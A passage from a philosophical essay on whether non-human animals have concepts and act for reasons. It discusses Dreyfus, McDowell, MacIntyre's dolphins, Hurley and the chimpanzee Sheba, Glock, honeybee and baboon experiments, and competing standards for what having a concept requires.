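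Dreyfus also said too little about what happens when an animal's coping breaks down. Suppose the antelope finds that the bank where it always drinks has collapsed. It stops, looks around, and tries further along. Temple does much the same when the door handle sticks. Dreyfus reserved concepts for people who go on to make judgements, but he gave no reason to deny animals the earlier stage of noticing an obstacle and trying something else.

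### Dreyfus's challenge

Dreyfus ended his address by inviting philosophers to work together to show "how our conceptual capacities grow out of our nonconceptual ones". Temple calls this Dreyfus's challenge. An answer would describe each step from a creature that is drawn to water to one that can judge that there is water nearby, without assuming the abilities it is meant to explain. Dreyfus thought Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty had both seen the problem and left it unsolved.

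Dreyfus did not solve this problem either. He said that when we attend to things analytically, we turn affordances into objects with properties, and we can then have beliefs about those objects. But this describes the change and does not explain it. We still need to know why the antelope's close attention to the collapsed bank does not have the same result.

Temple argues that Dreyfus made his own challenge almost impossible to meet by agreeing with Sellars that having a concept means having mastered the use of a word. A child of eleven months may say "dog" when she sees one but often misapply the word and draw no conclusions from it. If she has the concept of a dog, it is hard to say why a trained parrot lacks the concept of red. If she lacks it, coping without concepts is enough to explain her use of the word, and perhaps everyone's. Temple's answer is to reject the link between concepts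 and language. Dreyfus might have said instead that the child has part of a concept and gains the rest as she learns what follows from something's being a dog. But if concepts can be acquired in parts, coping and thinking are not as sharply separate as Dreyfus's case against McDowell required.

McDowell declined the challenge. He thought people feel a need to explain how habits could give rise to reasons only if they already assume that reason and nature are separate. He also rejected the picture of the building, because he thought reason transforms an adult's coping and leaves no floor without concepts for thought to rest on. Dreyfus later offered to speak of a background instead of a ground floor, but he still held that it contains no concepts.

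McDowell may be right about adults, but he also thinks they began life as mere animals, so we need an account of the stages in between. If some of those stages come before a child's first words, other animals may have reached them too.

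## MacIntyre, Hurley and Glock: animals that act for reasons

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that dolphins, chimpanzees and some other animals have beliefs and act for reasons, much as children do before they can speak. He also argued that we could never have learned to reflect on our reasons if we had not first had reasons in the way these animals do. Susan Hurley and Hans-Johann Glock also defended the view that animals act for reasons, Hurley by examining how animals pursue their goals and Glock by asking what a reason is. All three accept that language gives human beings something important, but they think a creature can act for a reason without it.

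### What dolphins do

Dolphins are MacIntyre's main example. They live in groups, form alliances and spend a lot of time playing. When they hunt together, they search for fish, partly by echolocation, and herd the shoal into a tight group before they feed. Each dolphin's actions depend on what the others are doing and which way the fish turn. MacIntyre also drew on the work of the psychologist Louis Herman, whose captive dolphins learned to follow instructions in gestures or sounds. The order of the signs determined, for example, whether a dolphin was to take the hoop to the pipe or the pipe to the hoop.

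MacIntyre argued that nobody can properly describe such a hunt without mentioning what the dolphins are after. If a dolphin swims past fish it could eat now and goes round to the far side of the shoal, its detour makes sense as a way of stopping the fish from scattering. Like Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, MacIntyre spoke of an animal's goods, the things it aims at that help it flourish as the kind of animal it is. He thought that if a dolphin does something in order to get such a good, it has a reason for doing it.

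He also said what makes a reason someone's own. *Still Waiting for Benedict*, a First Things review of the book, quotes his definition as one of the book's worst sentences. Put more simply, a result is a person's reason for doing something if she judges that the action will have that result, and would not do it if she judged otherwise, unless she also had some other good in view. By this test, the dolphin has a reason to circle if it would stop once it no longer expected circling to hold the fish. But the test assumes that the dolphin makes judgments, and stopping alone would not show that it does, since Davidson's heat-seeking missile would also change course if its sensors picked up something different.

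MacIntyre therefore had to answer Davidson's doubts about animal belief. One of his examples is a young cat that catches a shrew, treats it like a mouse, eats some of it and is violently sick. After that it leaves shrews alone but still hunts mice. MacIntyre took this to show that the cat had learned to tell shrews from mice. He may be right, but sickness can put an animal off a food without changing any belief about what the food is. Someone who was once ill after eating oysters may find them disgusting without having changed her mind about what they are.

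MacIntyre's argument is stronger for changes that an animal sees happening. If a cat is watching a box with a mouse behind it, and the mouse runs behind a chair, the cat turns to the chair. As Patheos' *The Mark of Man* explains, MacIntyre found a simple distinction between true and false in the way an animal changes its beliefs when it perceives a change. The comparison with a thermostat applies here too, so we would also need to see what the cat does when it finds nothing behind the chair.

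*MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human* objects that MacIntyre argues in a circle, because he infers an animal's reasoning from the action that the reasoning is meant to explain. His argument would be circular if he had only one action to go on. But if the dolphin is trying to keep the shoal together, we can predict that it will move to wherever a gap opens, and that prediction could turn out to be false. White (2013), in *Humans and Dolphins*, objects instead that MacIntyre unintentionally looks at dolphins from a human point of view. If White is right, MacIntyre may have missed some of what dolphins can do, but it doesn't follow that they have no reasons at all.

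### One line between humans and all other animals

MacIntyre thought Heidegger was wrong to draw a single line between human beings and all other animals. Heidegger's claims about bees might be true of bees, but MacIntyre thought that research on dolphins and chimpanzees had refuted them as claims about animals in general. He made a similar complaint about Gadamer's distinction between having a world and living in an environment, which McDowell had adopted. Some animals might only cope with immediate problems and opportunities, but dolphins also explore and play. MacIntyre preferred to place animals on a scale, with some much closer to us than others.

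The complaint about Heidegger is fair, but it does not show that there is no line between humans and other animals. Invertebrates are as varied as sponges and octopuses, yet none of them has a backbone. McDowell could accept everything MacIntyre says about dolphins and still hold that they cannot step back from their inclinations. But a philosopher who describes other animals only by what they lack has little reason to study their abilities closely, and may overlook the ones from which ours developed.

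For this reason MacIntyre called intelligent animals prelinguistic rather than non-linguistic. According to a review of *Dependent Rational Animals* in *New Blackfriars* (2000), he meant that they already have some of the abilities we need to learn to talk. The word is a little misleading, since dolphins are not in the process of learning to talk. Both the word and his best argument fit infants better.

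### The reasons an infant already has

MacIntyre argued that reflecting on our reasons presupposes that "we already have such reasons about which we can reflect" (quoted in Humanum Review's *I Am My Animal Body*). Suppose a one-year-old crawls round a table to get a ball that has rolled behind it. At three, she does the same and can explain that the table was in the way. On MacIntyre's view, she has learned to talk and think about a kind of reason that she already had at one.

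MacIntyre agreed with McDowell that something important changes as the child grows up. She becomes what MacIntyre called an independent practical reasoner only when she can stand back from her desires and ask whether what she wants is good for her, and she needs other people to teach her this. But he thought that even adults reasoning in words still depend on their earlier abilities to recognise things and tell them apart, which intelligent animals share.

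McDowell could reply that the child has only a precursor of a reason until she can ask whether to go round the table. Boyle's transformative view would strengthen this reply, because it implies that what she reflects on at three is not something she already had at one.

MacIntyre's argument does not rule this out. But when the three-year-old explains why she went round, she mentions the table, not her own powers of reflection. When she was one, she also went round the table because it was in the way. If McDowell counts this as her reason at three but not at one, he has to say what has changed other than that she can now mention it and question it.

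### Hurley's islands of reason

Susan Hurley argued in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) that philosophers had made the mind too intellectual by taking reasons for belief as their model. If we start with beliefs and the evidence for them, we soon need premises and conclusions, and therefore concepts. But an animal that never tries to justify a belief might still do one thing for the sake of another. Hurley expanded this view in a 2006 chapter, *Making sense of animals*.

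Hurley used "conceptual abilities" in a demanding sense that requires meeting Evans's generality constraint and being able to make the same kind of inference about any subject. She argued that an animal without such abilities can still have reasons of its own if it can use different means to the same end and the same means to different ends, and if it can make mistakes. She did not mind if others said that such an animal has rudimentary conceptual abilities.

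An animal separates means from ends when it can try different means to the same end, or use the same means for different ends. Experiments on rats show that an animal can have this ability in part. Rats learn to approach a place where food usually appears, and they keep approaching it even when doing so cancels the food. But rats that have learned to press a lever for food press it less once pressing no longer produces any. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, on whom Hurley relied, therefore counted the lever pressing, but not the approach, as intentional action.

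The results are different when the rats' desire for the food changes. If the experimenters make rats dislike sugar by pairing it with nausea, the rats immediately approach the place less, but they keep pressing the lever until they have tasted the sugar again. So the pressing depends on what the rats have learned about how to get the sugar, but it is slow to reflect a change in what they want. Hurley concluded that flexibility is not all or nothing.

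An animal may also be able to use a reason in only one part of its life. Suppose a monkey has seen A dominate B and B dominate C, and works out that A dominates C without having seen the two together. It might be unable to make the same inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. Hurley would say that this monkey is on an island of practical rationality. It has reasons for what it does around A and C, but cannot apply the same reasoning to the trees.

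Chimpanzees may have an island of this kind. In one experiment, a helper watches someone hide food in one of two boxes, then leaves. Someone swaps the boxes while the helper is away, so the helper returns and points to the wrong one. Chimpanzees choose that box even though they saw the swap. Yet when a low-ranking chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food, it goes for the food more often if the dominant did not see it being hidden. Hurley speculated that chimpanzees can take account of what others have seen when competing but not when cooperating. She also mentioned the simpler possibility that low-ranking chimpanzees learn not to try for food if the dominant was present when it was hidden.

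Humans have something like islands too. Peter Wason asked people which of four cards, showing D, F, 3 and 7, they should turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the D and the 7, but 90 to 95% of people get it wrong. They do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, perhaps because they are good at spotting cheats. Hurley thought people have a general ability to reason even when they do not use it, and that language "provides bridges that finally link these islands together".

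### When an animal makes a mistake

A thermostat also does different things in different circumstances to reach the same target. Hurley did not think it has reasons, because nothing about it determines whether it has failed to reach one target or succeeded in reaching another. She thought two things together can determine this for an animal. An animal controls what it does in more complex ways, and may even try out an action in imagination before performing it. It also has an evolutionary history that gives its abilities functions, so what it does can differ from what it ought to do. If a thirsty antelope walks to a dry riverbed, we can say that it has chosen a bad means of getting water, not a good means of getting to dust.

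Functions are not enough, since a heart can fail to do its job without making a mistake. Hurley therefore also required complex control, but she admitted she had no "knockdown argument" that the two together are enough. She replied that creatures with concepts raise the same problem. Suppose someone makes correct inferences about who outranks whom but fails to make the same inferences about trees. That person may have misapplied a general rule or correctly followed a rule that covers only people, and we can't tell which just from knowing that the person has concepts.

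So critics cannot treat this as a problem only for animals. Davidson would still ask whether the antelope's mistake was a mistake from its own point of view. Hurley could reply that if the antelope stops at the riverbed, looks around and sets off for another pool, the failure matters to what it is trying to do, whether or not it has the idea of being wrong.

### The chimpanzee who pointed to the larger pile

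Hurley's main example is Sheba, a chimpanzee at Ohio State University. Boysen (1993) explains in *Counting in Chimpanzees* that she had meant to study whether one chimpanzee would deceive another. By then Sheba had been learning about numbers for years and could use the numerals from 0 to 8. On each trial, Sheba saw two dishes with different numbers of candies and pointed to one. The experimenter gave the candies in that dish to a second chimpanzee, Sarah, and those in the other dish to Sheba. To get more candies, Sheba had to point to the dish with fewer.

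She did not learn to do this in eight sessions with one candy against two, nor in eight with one against four, nor in eight with one against six. When Sarah took over the pointing, she did no better. Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, report that both animals tended to choose the larger number. (Boysen's accounts of the early sessions differ. The 1993 chapter puts Sheba's choices at chance, whereas Boysen and Hallberg, in *Primate Numerical Competence*, write that the first chimpanzee chose the larger number on nearly every trial.)

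Boysen then replaced the candies with numerals on cards. In the first three sessions, Sheba pointed to the smaller numeral on 8, 9 and 10 of 12 trials. When Boysen brought back the candies, Sheba was right on only 2 of 12 trials. The next day, with numerals, she was right on 9. Over nine sessions, she made the better choice on 53 of 72 trials with numerals and 6 of 36 with candies. Every pair of numerals had included a 1, so she might have learned to point to that. Boysen therefore ran eight more sessions, four with candies and four with pairs from all the numerals Sheba knew, and the results were almost the same.

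Other chimpanzees had the same problem as Sheba, even without a rival in the room. Boysen and Hallberg report that five chimpanzees, tested without a partner for 20 sessions of 16 trials, made the better choice only 26 to 31% of the time. In *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees* (1996), Boysen, Berntson and colleagues found that all their animals improved at once when numerals replaced the candies. Using rocks instead made no significant difference to the group's performance, so the chimpanzees may have been drawn to the larger quantity itself, not only to more candy.

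Hurley suggested that the numerals gave Sheba a reason that she did not have when she was looking at candies. If so, she had that reason only when she was working with symbols. Boysen thought that Sheba had already learned the rule and that the candies kept her from acting on it. If Boysen was right, Sheba still had a reason when she was looking at the candies, just as a man has a reason to stop drinking when he knows that another drink will spoil his morning but takes it anyway.

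To support her own explanation, Hurley cited a later experiment that paired candies with a numeral. If the trouble was that Sheba and the others could not resist candies, they should have found this especially hard when the alternative was a written number. Yet three of five chimpanzees did as well with these mixed pairs as with two numerals. Hurley noted that still later work on mixed pairs had produced different results, and said she needed the case only to illustrate a possibility.

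Boysen's explanation would be stronger if Sheba had clearly known the rule before she saw any numerals in this task. Boysen stresses that Sheba was right from the first trial, but someone guessing would get at least 8 out of 12 about one time in five. Sheba may have learned the rule during the first few sessions with numerals. Either way, she used it with numerals but not when candies were in front of her.

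Gadamer and McDowell might find some support here, since a symbol seems to have given Sheba the distance from food that they think comes with language. But numerals on cards are much simpler than sentences, and some apes need no symbols. Vlamings and colleagues (2006), in *How the great apes perform on the reversed contingency task*, tested chimpanzees, orangutans, bonobos and gorillas with food, and some animals of each species solved the problem. The apes did better when they could not see the food directly. Uher and Call (2008), in a follow-up study, confirmed that some apes can overcome their preference for the larger amount without any change to the procedure.

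### Whether everyday psychology is the right tool

Hurley explained what animals do in terms of what they want and perceive, much as we explain one another, an approach philosophers call folk psychology. Kim Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with her that an animal can be much more than a bundle of habits without being a full human agent, but doubts that folk psychology is the right way to describe these intermediate cases. We use folk psychology to coordinate with other people and hold them responsible, and Sterelny thinks these uses do not arise with animals. If it is not a good account of how human minds work inside, we should not expect it to be a good account of animal minds either.

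Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a related worry in "Folk Psychology under Stress", a comment from the same year. Philosophers have not settled whether words like "belief" and "intention" are meant to pick out parts of the mind's causal machinery. Until they do, it is unclear what we are claiming when we say that an animal has an intention.

Hurley replied that people do coordinate with animals, and that many people in history have probably worked more with animals than with strangers from distant cultures. We also try to understand people in old books, though we will never coordinate with them. She also did not think that a true description of someone's reasons has to match the layout of that person's brain. Even if the brain turned out to be a reliable but unreadable "bowl of spaghetti", the person could still have gone to the shop because she wanted milk.

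This is plausible about the milk, but Sheba is a harder case. To find out whether the candies blocked a reason she had or the numerals gave her a new one, we would probably have to study how she stores and uses what she learns. Hurley conceded that the two explanations are hard to separate in practice. Sterelny therefore has a point, but his objection does not show that the familiar words are useless. A rat that presses a lever less when pressing stops bringing food differs from one that would press regardless, and it is natural to say the first was pressing in order to get food.

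### Glock: reasons are facts

Hans-Johann Glock, a German philosopher in Zurich, tried to rebut one common ground for denying that animals have reasons. *Practical Animal Reasoning* (Niederl 2021) explains his argument, which he published in 2019. Glock argued that for behaviour to count as action, the animal must be able to respond to the same stimulus in different ways, as a dog does when it learns not to attack strangers. It must also have beliefs that are separate from its desires. Leopard frogs are said to snap at any small dark spot they see, whether or not it is a fly and whether or not they are hungry. A pig, by contrast, looks for mud only when it wants to wallow. For Glock, the pig is acting to achieve a goal of its own, and that goal counts as a reason for which it acts.

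Glock then argued that reasons are facts, not states of mind. If a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, her reason is that it is raining, not that she believes it is. She has to be aware of the rain, but not of her belief. An antelope that runs from a lion likewise has to notice the lion, but not its own belief that a lion is there. If Glock is right, an animal can act for reasons without the belief about a belief that Davidson required, or the attention to its own mind that Korsgaard thought only human beings have.

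Cases in which the animal is wrong are less clear. Suppose an antelope runs from a log that it takes for a crocodile. It cannot have run for the fact that a crocodile was there, because there was none. Glock allowed that one can act on a "potential fact", and other philosophers speak of apparent reasons. With either phrase, we explain the flight by how things seemed to the antelope. This does not undo Glock's main point, because it seemed to the antelope that something was in the water, not in its mind. But to act for a reason, an animal must then be able to represent things as being a way they are not, as well as track facts.

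Glock considered the objection that to act in light of a reason, one must be able to reflect on it, which requires the concept of a reason and therefore language. Niederl finds this objection in McDowell, Davidson and Brandom, among others. Glock denied that one must be able to reflect. Like MacIntyre, he held that nobody could learn to reflect on her reasons without already having some, and he thought that requiring the reflection to come first would lead to an infinite regress. But someone could hold that reflection is necessary without holding that it must come first. A creature might begin to act for reasons and become able to reflect on them at the same time, just as one person becomes a buyer at the same moment that another becomes a seller.

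McDowell does not need this objection. He accepts that an antelope responds to reasons when it runs from a lion. He would say that the antelope may be aware of a fact that is a reason without being aware that the fact is a reason, as a passenger may be aware of the man in the next seat without knowing that he is a spy. Glock agreed with much of this. He thought that reflecting on reasons as reasons takes some mastery of words such as "why" and "because", which small children have and animals do not. He and McDowell differ mainly over whether an animal that cannot reflect in this way can still be rational, and Glock thought that it can. Niederl thinks Glock conceded too much, because on Glock's own account of concepts, an animal could have the concept of a reason without having a word for it.

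## What it takes to have a concept

To settle whether Niederl or Glock is right about the concept of a reason, we need to know what having a concept involves. For the antelope's concept of danger, philosophers have proposed at least four standards:

- *Sorting*: the antelope reliably treats dangerous things in one way and harmless things in another.
- *Recombination*: it can combine its representation of danger with its other representations, so that it can think of the bushes as dangerous and also of the far bank as dangerous.
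- *Independence from the stimulus*: it can think of the far bank as dangerous when nothing around it prompts the thought.
- *Justification*: it can consider whether the bushes really are dangerous, and give up the thought if it finds no good reason for it.

*The architecture of higher thought* (Weiskopf 2020) traces the ranking of mental abilities back to Aristotle, who put the powers that keep a creature alive below perception, and perception below intellect. But animals need not acquire these four abilities in this order. An animal might be able to remember one absent thing, such as its nest, but combine that memory with hardly anything else.

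### Sorting, and "same" in honeybees

Pigeons can learn to sort pictures by whether they show a tree or a person. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, warns that the birds may only be grouping visual elements that such pictures share. Someone with the concept of a tree can also draw conclusions from the fact that something is a tree, and the sorting does not show that pigeons can do this.

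Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, gives the example of an Australian digger wasp, which builds a tower over the hole where she lays her eggs. When the tower is three times as long as her body, she stops and builds a bell on top. She measures accurately, but it would be odd to say that she has the concept of three body lengths, because the measurement does nothing except end one activity and start another. If an experimenter buries the tower in sand, the wasp makes no adjustment, and the structure becomes useless.

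Honeybees can sort things in a more impressive way. In an experiment that Martin Giurfa and colleagues published in 2001, bees flew into a Y-shaped maze to collect sugar solution. As *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* explains, each bee saw a sample at the entrance and then chose between two targets, one in each arm, only one of which matched it. The sugar was always behind the match, but the arm that held it changed at random, so a bee that guessed would be right half the time. One group trained with two coloured discs and another with two black-and-white gratings, one vertical and one horizontal. The experimenters then tested the colour-trained bees on the gratings, which those bees had never seen, to find out whether they had learned only about those colours or about matching in general.

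The bees chose the matching grating. According to *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, they also transferred what they had learned from one sense to another, which nobody had shown in non-human primates. Other bees learned the opposite rule, to choose whichever target differed from the sample.

This looks like a grasp of sameness, but it may have a simpler explanation. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* describes a computer model based on the parts of a bee's brain that handle learning. Cells in the model respond less strongly to a stimulus when it is repeated. The network can therefore learn to choose the match, whether the stimuli are colours or gratings, by approaching whichever one produces the weaker response.

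If the model is right, a bee can solve the problem by registering only that a sight is no longer fresh, without representing one thing as the same as another. The model does not prove that real bees do this, and a simple mechanism would not rule out a concept, since human concepts must depend on some mechanism too. But a person who has the concept of sameness can use it for other purposes, such as noticing that two keys on a table are the same. We would have better evidence that bees have the concept if what they learned in the maze also helped them with a quite different task.

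### The generality constraint

Evans set out his generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Let *a* and *b* be a thinker's concepts of individuals, *F* and *G* her concepts of properties, and *R* and *K* her concepts of relations. The constraint then says:

1. If she can think *Fa*, she can think *Ga* for every *G* that she has, and *Fb* for every *b* that she has.
2. If she can think *aRb*, she can also think *bRa* and *aKb*, and so on for every individual and relation of which she has a concept.

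Evans's reason was that thinking *Fa* uses two separate abilities, one for thinking of *a* and one for thinking of something as *F*. Anyone who has both should be able to use each without the other. If an antelope could think that the bushes were dangerous but could not think that anything else was, we would have little reason to think its thought had a separate part for danger.

Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that the constraint can be almost trivial or almost impossible to meet, depending on what counts as being able to think something and how many combinations are required. Evans excluded combinations that make no sense, such as that Caesar is a prime number, and conceded that our own thought might only approximate to the ideal. Clapp and Duhau note that we understand "Obama passed the health care bill" but have little idea what would make "The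 health care bill passed Obama" true. If people do not meet the strictest version, it would be unfair to hold animals to it. *The generality of particular thought* defends a weaker version that requires only a reasonable range of combinations.

Baboons provide a good test. Female baboons inherit their rank from their mothers, so whole families are ranked too. The biologist Thore Bergman and colleagues played recorded calls through hidden speakers to make it sound as if a higher-ranking baboon was submitting to a lower-ranking one. Scientific American reported that baboons paused and looked when they heard such a reversal, and paid more attention when the two quarrelling animals came from different families.

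Suppose that Nell and Flo come from different families and that Nell ranks higher. If we write *R* for "outranks" and *K* for "is kin to", and leave out thoughts about how either baboon is related to herself, there are four combinations:

- *Nell R Flo*
- *Flo R Nell*
- *Nell K Flo*
- *Flo K Nell*

The experiment supports attributing the two thoughts about rank to the listener. If she pauses when Nell seems to submit to Flo, she apparently expects Nell to outrank Flo and takes the calls to mean that Flo outranks Nell. She might instead have reacted only because she had never heard those calls in that order. But that would not easily explain why reversals between families attracted more attention, unless ranks within families change more often.

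The evidence about kinship is weaker. Listeners seem to know which baboons belong to the same family, and this affects how they react to a reversal. But because kinship is mutual, the thought that Nell is kin to Flo is much the same as the thought that Flo is kin to Nell, and both are false. No recording suggested that unrelated baboons were kin, so the experiment did not test whether a listener could think this. An experimenter could try playing an infant's scream followed by an answering call from another infant's mother. The experiment also did not test whether a baboon can combine her concept of Nell with anything outside social life, such as being nearer to the water than Flo, or whether she thinks about rank when she hears no calls.

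Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who worked on the baboon study with Bergman, concluded that baboons have a language of thought. They held that baboon thought is propositional, open-ended and rule-governed, with distinct values and a hierarchical structure. In a talk listed by RuCCS (2009), the cognitive science centre at Rutgers University, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued that a way of representing things could have all these features and still fall well short of a language.

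A baboon would recombine its representations systematically, but within a narrow range, if its social knowledge worked like a family tree. If we draw each family as a branch and put higher-ranking baboons further to the left, the tree shows who outranks whom and who is kin to whom. We can represent any troop by moving the names around. But the tree cannot show that either Nell or Flo is in charge without showing which, and it cannot represent water or lions.

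### Whether a bee meets a weaker version

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks the range can be much narrower still. In *Invertebrate Minds*, he requires only that a creature that can think *Fa* can also think *Fb* for some other *b*, and *Ga* for some other *G*. He argues that this is enough to show that the creature's thoughts have parts that affect what it does.

Suppose a honeybee has the information that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. It flies north if it is at the hive and wants nectar, and south if it is at the nectar and wants to go home. It uses the same information to reach two different goals, and its direction depends on how that information combines with where it is and what it wants.

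Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to leave for a feeder, released them elsewhere and followed them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction that would have taken them from the hive to the feeder. Then they circled, and then flew straight to the hive, or to the feeder first and then the hive. Carruthers argues that to fly straight to the feeder, the bees had to work out a new route from wherever they were, using something like a map. The digger wasp's building behaviour shows no such flexibility.

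The bee's abilities may not combine, however. Outside the hive bees steer by the sun, but in the darkness inside they use gravity and smell. A bee might therefore think that nectar is 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is above it, but be unable to think that nectar is 200 metres north of the brood chamber. Carruthers accepts this, and says that human beings can combine almost any concepts because they can suppose things, as a child does when she pretends that a banana is a telephone. But supposing is useful only to a creature that already has beliefs and makes plans, so he thinks it cannot be what gave our ancestors minds.

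That may be right about minds, but it does not show that the weaker constraint is strong enough for concepts. Aguilera Dreyse imagines a mechanism that can form a few combinations, all fixed from birth. It would satisfy the constraint but could never use its representations for anything new. It is also doubtful that a bee uses the same concept of yellow for flowers and for a hive if it recognises them with separate mechanisms. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) argues more generally that minds made up of separate mechanisms, as Carruthers describes them, cannot support conceptual thought.

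Clapp and Duhau make the opposite objection. If a bee has two separate systems, a thought that mixes the two is not grammatical in either, so even the strict constraint does not require the bee to have it. But a creature could then meet the strict constraint by having many small systems and no general ability. The constraint is therefore informative only if we also ask how much of what an animal knows belongs to a single system.

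Calvo Garzón, in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, thinks that plants also have minds by Carruthers's standard, and takes this as a reason to reject the standard. Carruthers could answer that a bee flying to and from a feeder uses one stored piece of information for different purposes, while a plant growing towards the light does not. The bee's flights are good evidence that its knowledge of places has reusable parts, but much weaker evidence that it has a concept of a hive it can use outside navigation.

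### Thinking of what is not there

In "Putting Thoughts to Work" (2009), Camp proposed that concepts must be systematic and independent of the stimulus. Temple describes concepts in Camp's sense as representations that a creature can recombine systematically and spontaneously.

She connected the two requirements with planning. Suppose an antelope finds its usual waterhole dry. To plan, it has to think of another waterhole that it cannot see, and perhaps combine this with the thought that lions lie there in the evening. If it could combine these thoughts only when the other waterhole and the lions were in front of it, the combination would come too late to help. If it could think of the other waterhole but not connect it with lions, it could not take the danger into account. An animal with both abilities can think about problems that it does not currently perceive.

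Honeybees are a difficult case for this standard. A bee dancing in the hive represents nectar that may be hundreds of metres away. But coming home with nectar sets off the dance, and the dance sends other bees to the flowers. Bees may never think about the flowers unless one of these events prompts them. Carruthers would point out that bees do not simply obey the dance. In one experiment, James and Carol Gould put sugar solution on a boat in the middle of a lake. Bees came back from the boat and danced, but none of the bees that followed the dance flew out. As the experimenters moved the boat closer to the far shore, more and more of the bees following the dance flew out. Perhaps they checked the dance against a mental map and rejected a location in open water, but even then, the dance had made them consult the map.

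Western scrub jays, which hide different kinds of food and return for them later, come closer to what Camp had in mind. Nicola Clayton and colleagues found that once the jays had learned separately that some foods spoil faster than others, they went first to where they had hidden the faster-spoiling foods. A jay that does this combines what it remembers about a place with something it learned elsewhere, before it can see or smell the food.

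Even if hunger prompted the jay to search, something prompts most human thoughts too, so Camp's requirement makes more sense as a matter of degree. The less an animal's present surroundings and needs determine which thoughts it has, the better its claim to concepts. Gadamer also considered detachment from present needs part of having a world, though he thought this detachment came with language. The jays suggest that an animal can have some of it without language.

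### Objections to the highest standard

None of these abilities meets McDowell's standard of justification. He regards this use of the word "concept" as a choice, but Hilary Putnam and Alice Crary both think it is a bad one.

Putnam thought that there are simpler relatives of our concepts, which he called "proto-concepts". His example in *Renewing Philosophy* (1992) is a dog that recognises meat. If someone gives it a convincing substitute, the dog may have mistaken the substitute for meat or correctly recognised something with a certain smell and taste, and Putnam thought that nothing about the dog settles which. The example shows that an animal's concepts may be less definite than ours, but not that it has none. A two-year-old who says "sausage" when she sees a vegetarian one is in much the same position as the dog, and most people would still say that she has some idea of sausages.

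Crary (2012), in *Dogs and Concepts*, accepts McDowell's view that human awareness is conceptual throughout, and agrees that he does not think animals are mindless. But she argues that it is hard to explain why critics are wrong to read him that way unless we replace his technical use of "concept" with a more flexible one. She thinks dogs can be at partial stages of rational development, with partial forms of freedom. She also argues against Richard Rorty's claim that concepts, language and the space of reasons all come to a bright child together at about age four, without having existed before in even the most primitive form.

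Crary also answers Davidson, who doubted that it made sense to ask whether Malcolm's dog was thinking of the oak or of the oldest tree. Suppose she is walking her dog along a street named after President Kennedy. The dog may believe that they are walking on a street without believing that the street is named after a president. So some descriptions of what the dog believes are better than others. This shows how we could describe a dog's beliefs if it had concepts, but we would still need evidence that it has a concept of a street. It would be some evidence if the dog expected cars on unfamiliar streets and stopped at their kerbs, but ran freely across equally wide paths in a park.

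McDowell's standard faces a further problem. Roskies (2004), in *Enzo and Me*, argues that if all human experience already depends on concepts, we cannot explain how anyone learns a new concept from experience. At a wine tasting, for example, a beginner may learn to recognise tannins by noticing how the wine tastes. If she could not taste them without the concept, she would have nothing to learn it from, and it would have to be innate. McDowell could answer that she can first think of the taste as "that taste", which already involves a concept. Roskies replies that she must attend to the taste before she can call it "that", and that attending to it requires an experience that does not yet depend on the concept. This seems right, and if it is, some of our experience is of a kind that animals could share.

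### Temple's proposal

Temple rejects McDowell's standard but thinks Camp's fails to explain what is distinctive about human reason, because an animal could meet that standard by solving problems with recombined representations. To explain what is distinctive, Temple adds an account of objectivity from the philosopher John Haugeland.

For Haugeland, treating something as an object means holding it to standards for what is possible for it. If a chess player sees what looks like a rook moving diagonally, she cannot just accept both that it is a rook and that it made that move. Either it is not a rook, or she misperceived the move, or somebody broke the rules. She has to find out which, and if such things kept happening, she might have to conclude that they were not playing chess. The same applies to a log that looks like a crocodile but smells of wood. An antelope may respond to the look and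 then to the smell, but someone who treats the log as an object recognises that it cannot be both a crocodile and a piece of wood, and tries to find out which it is.

Temple arranges these abilities in a developmental sequence from representation, through concepts, to metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, and offers this as an answer to Dreyfus's challenge. On his view, which he calls "relaxed holism", concepts get their meaning from being combined with other concepts, as Brandom and McDowell also hold, but this does not require the ability to give reasons in speech.

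This account of how reason develops is more promising than one on which everything arrives with language. It also fits the evidence better, since jays and baboons can recombine representations without showing any sign of Haugeland's kind of commitment. But the last step is hard to explain. An animal that can combine "crocodile" with "smells of wood" might still accept the combination and drink. Temple has to show how the ability to form conflicting thoughts leads a creature to care about the conflict. McDowell and Brandom would say that other speakers teach us to care by refusing to let us hold both thoughts.

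### Facts or words

These philosophers might simply be using "concept" for different things. Roskies remarks that philosophers have no agreed framework for the term. Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, notes that "having the concept dog" sounds like a relation to a particular thing, but might be an idiom like "for Jerry's sake", which doesn't imply that there is a thing called a sake. If so, there may be no further fact about which of the four abilities is really having a concept.

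If everyone said which ability they meant by "having a concept", McDowell could accept that bees recombine information about places, and Carruthers could accept that no bee justifies its beliefs, without either changing his mind about bees.

McDowell and Carruthers could still disagree about what an animal's beliefs are like. McDowell allows that animals may have beliefs but denies that they have concepts, so he cannot hold that all beliefs consist of concepts in his sense. Carruthers holds that a belief must have parts that can occur in other beliefs. Whatever we call these parts, we can find out whether the antelope's belief that the bushes are dangerous has them by testing what else the antelope does with its idea of danger. The answer may well differ among antelopes, jays and bees.

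They could also disagree about how the abilities are related. For Temple, a child who learns to give reasons adds to concepts she already had. Boyle and McDowell think this ability transforms her earlier abilities. Choosing a definition does not settle this disagreement, though it would help to know whether children who reason better also recombine ideas more freely before they can speak.

Even a strict standard for concepts would not rule out acting for reasons. Hurley argued that an animal can act for its own reasons even if it cannot generalise them beyond one part of its life. Recognising a reason as a reason, however, takes more than combining thoughts, as a jay might combine the thought of a hiding place with the thought that the food there spoils quickly. If the jay later found that food still fresh, it would have to recognise this as counting against what it had believed.

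## Whether an animal can treat a reason as a reason

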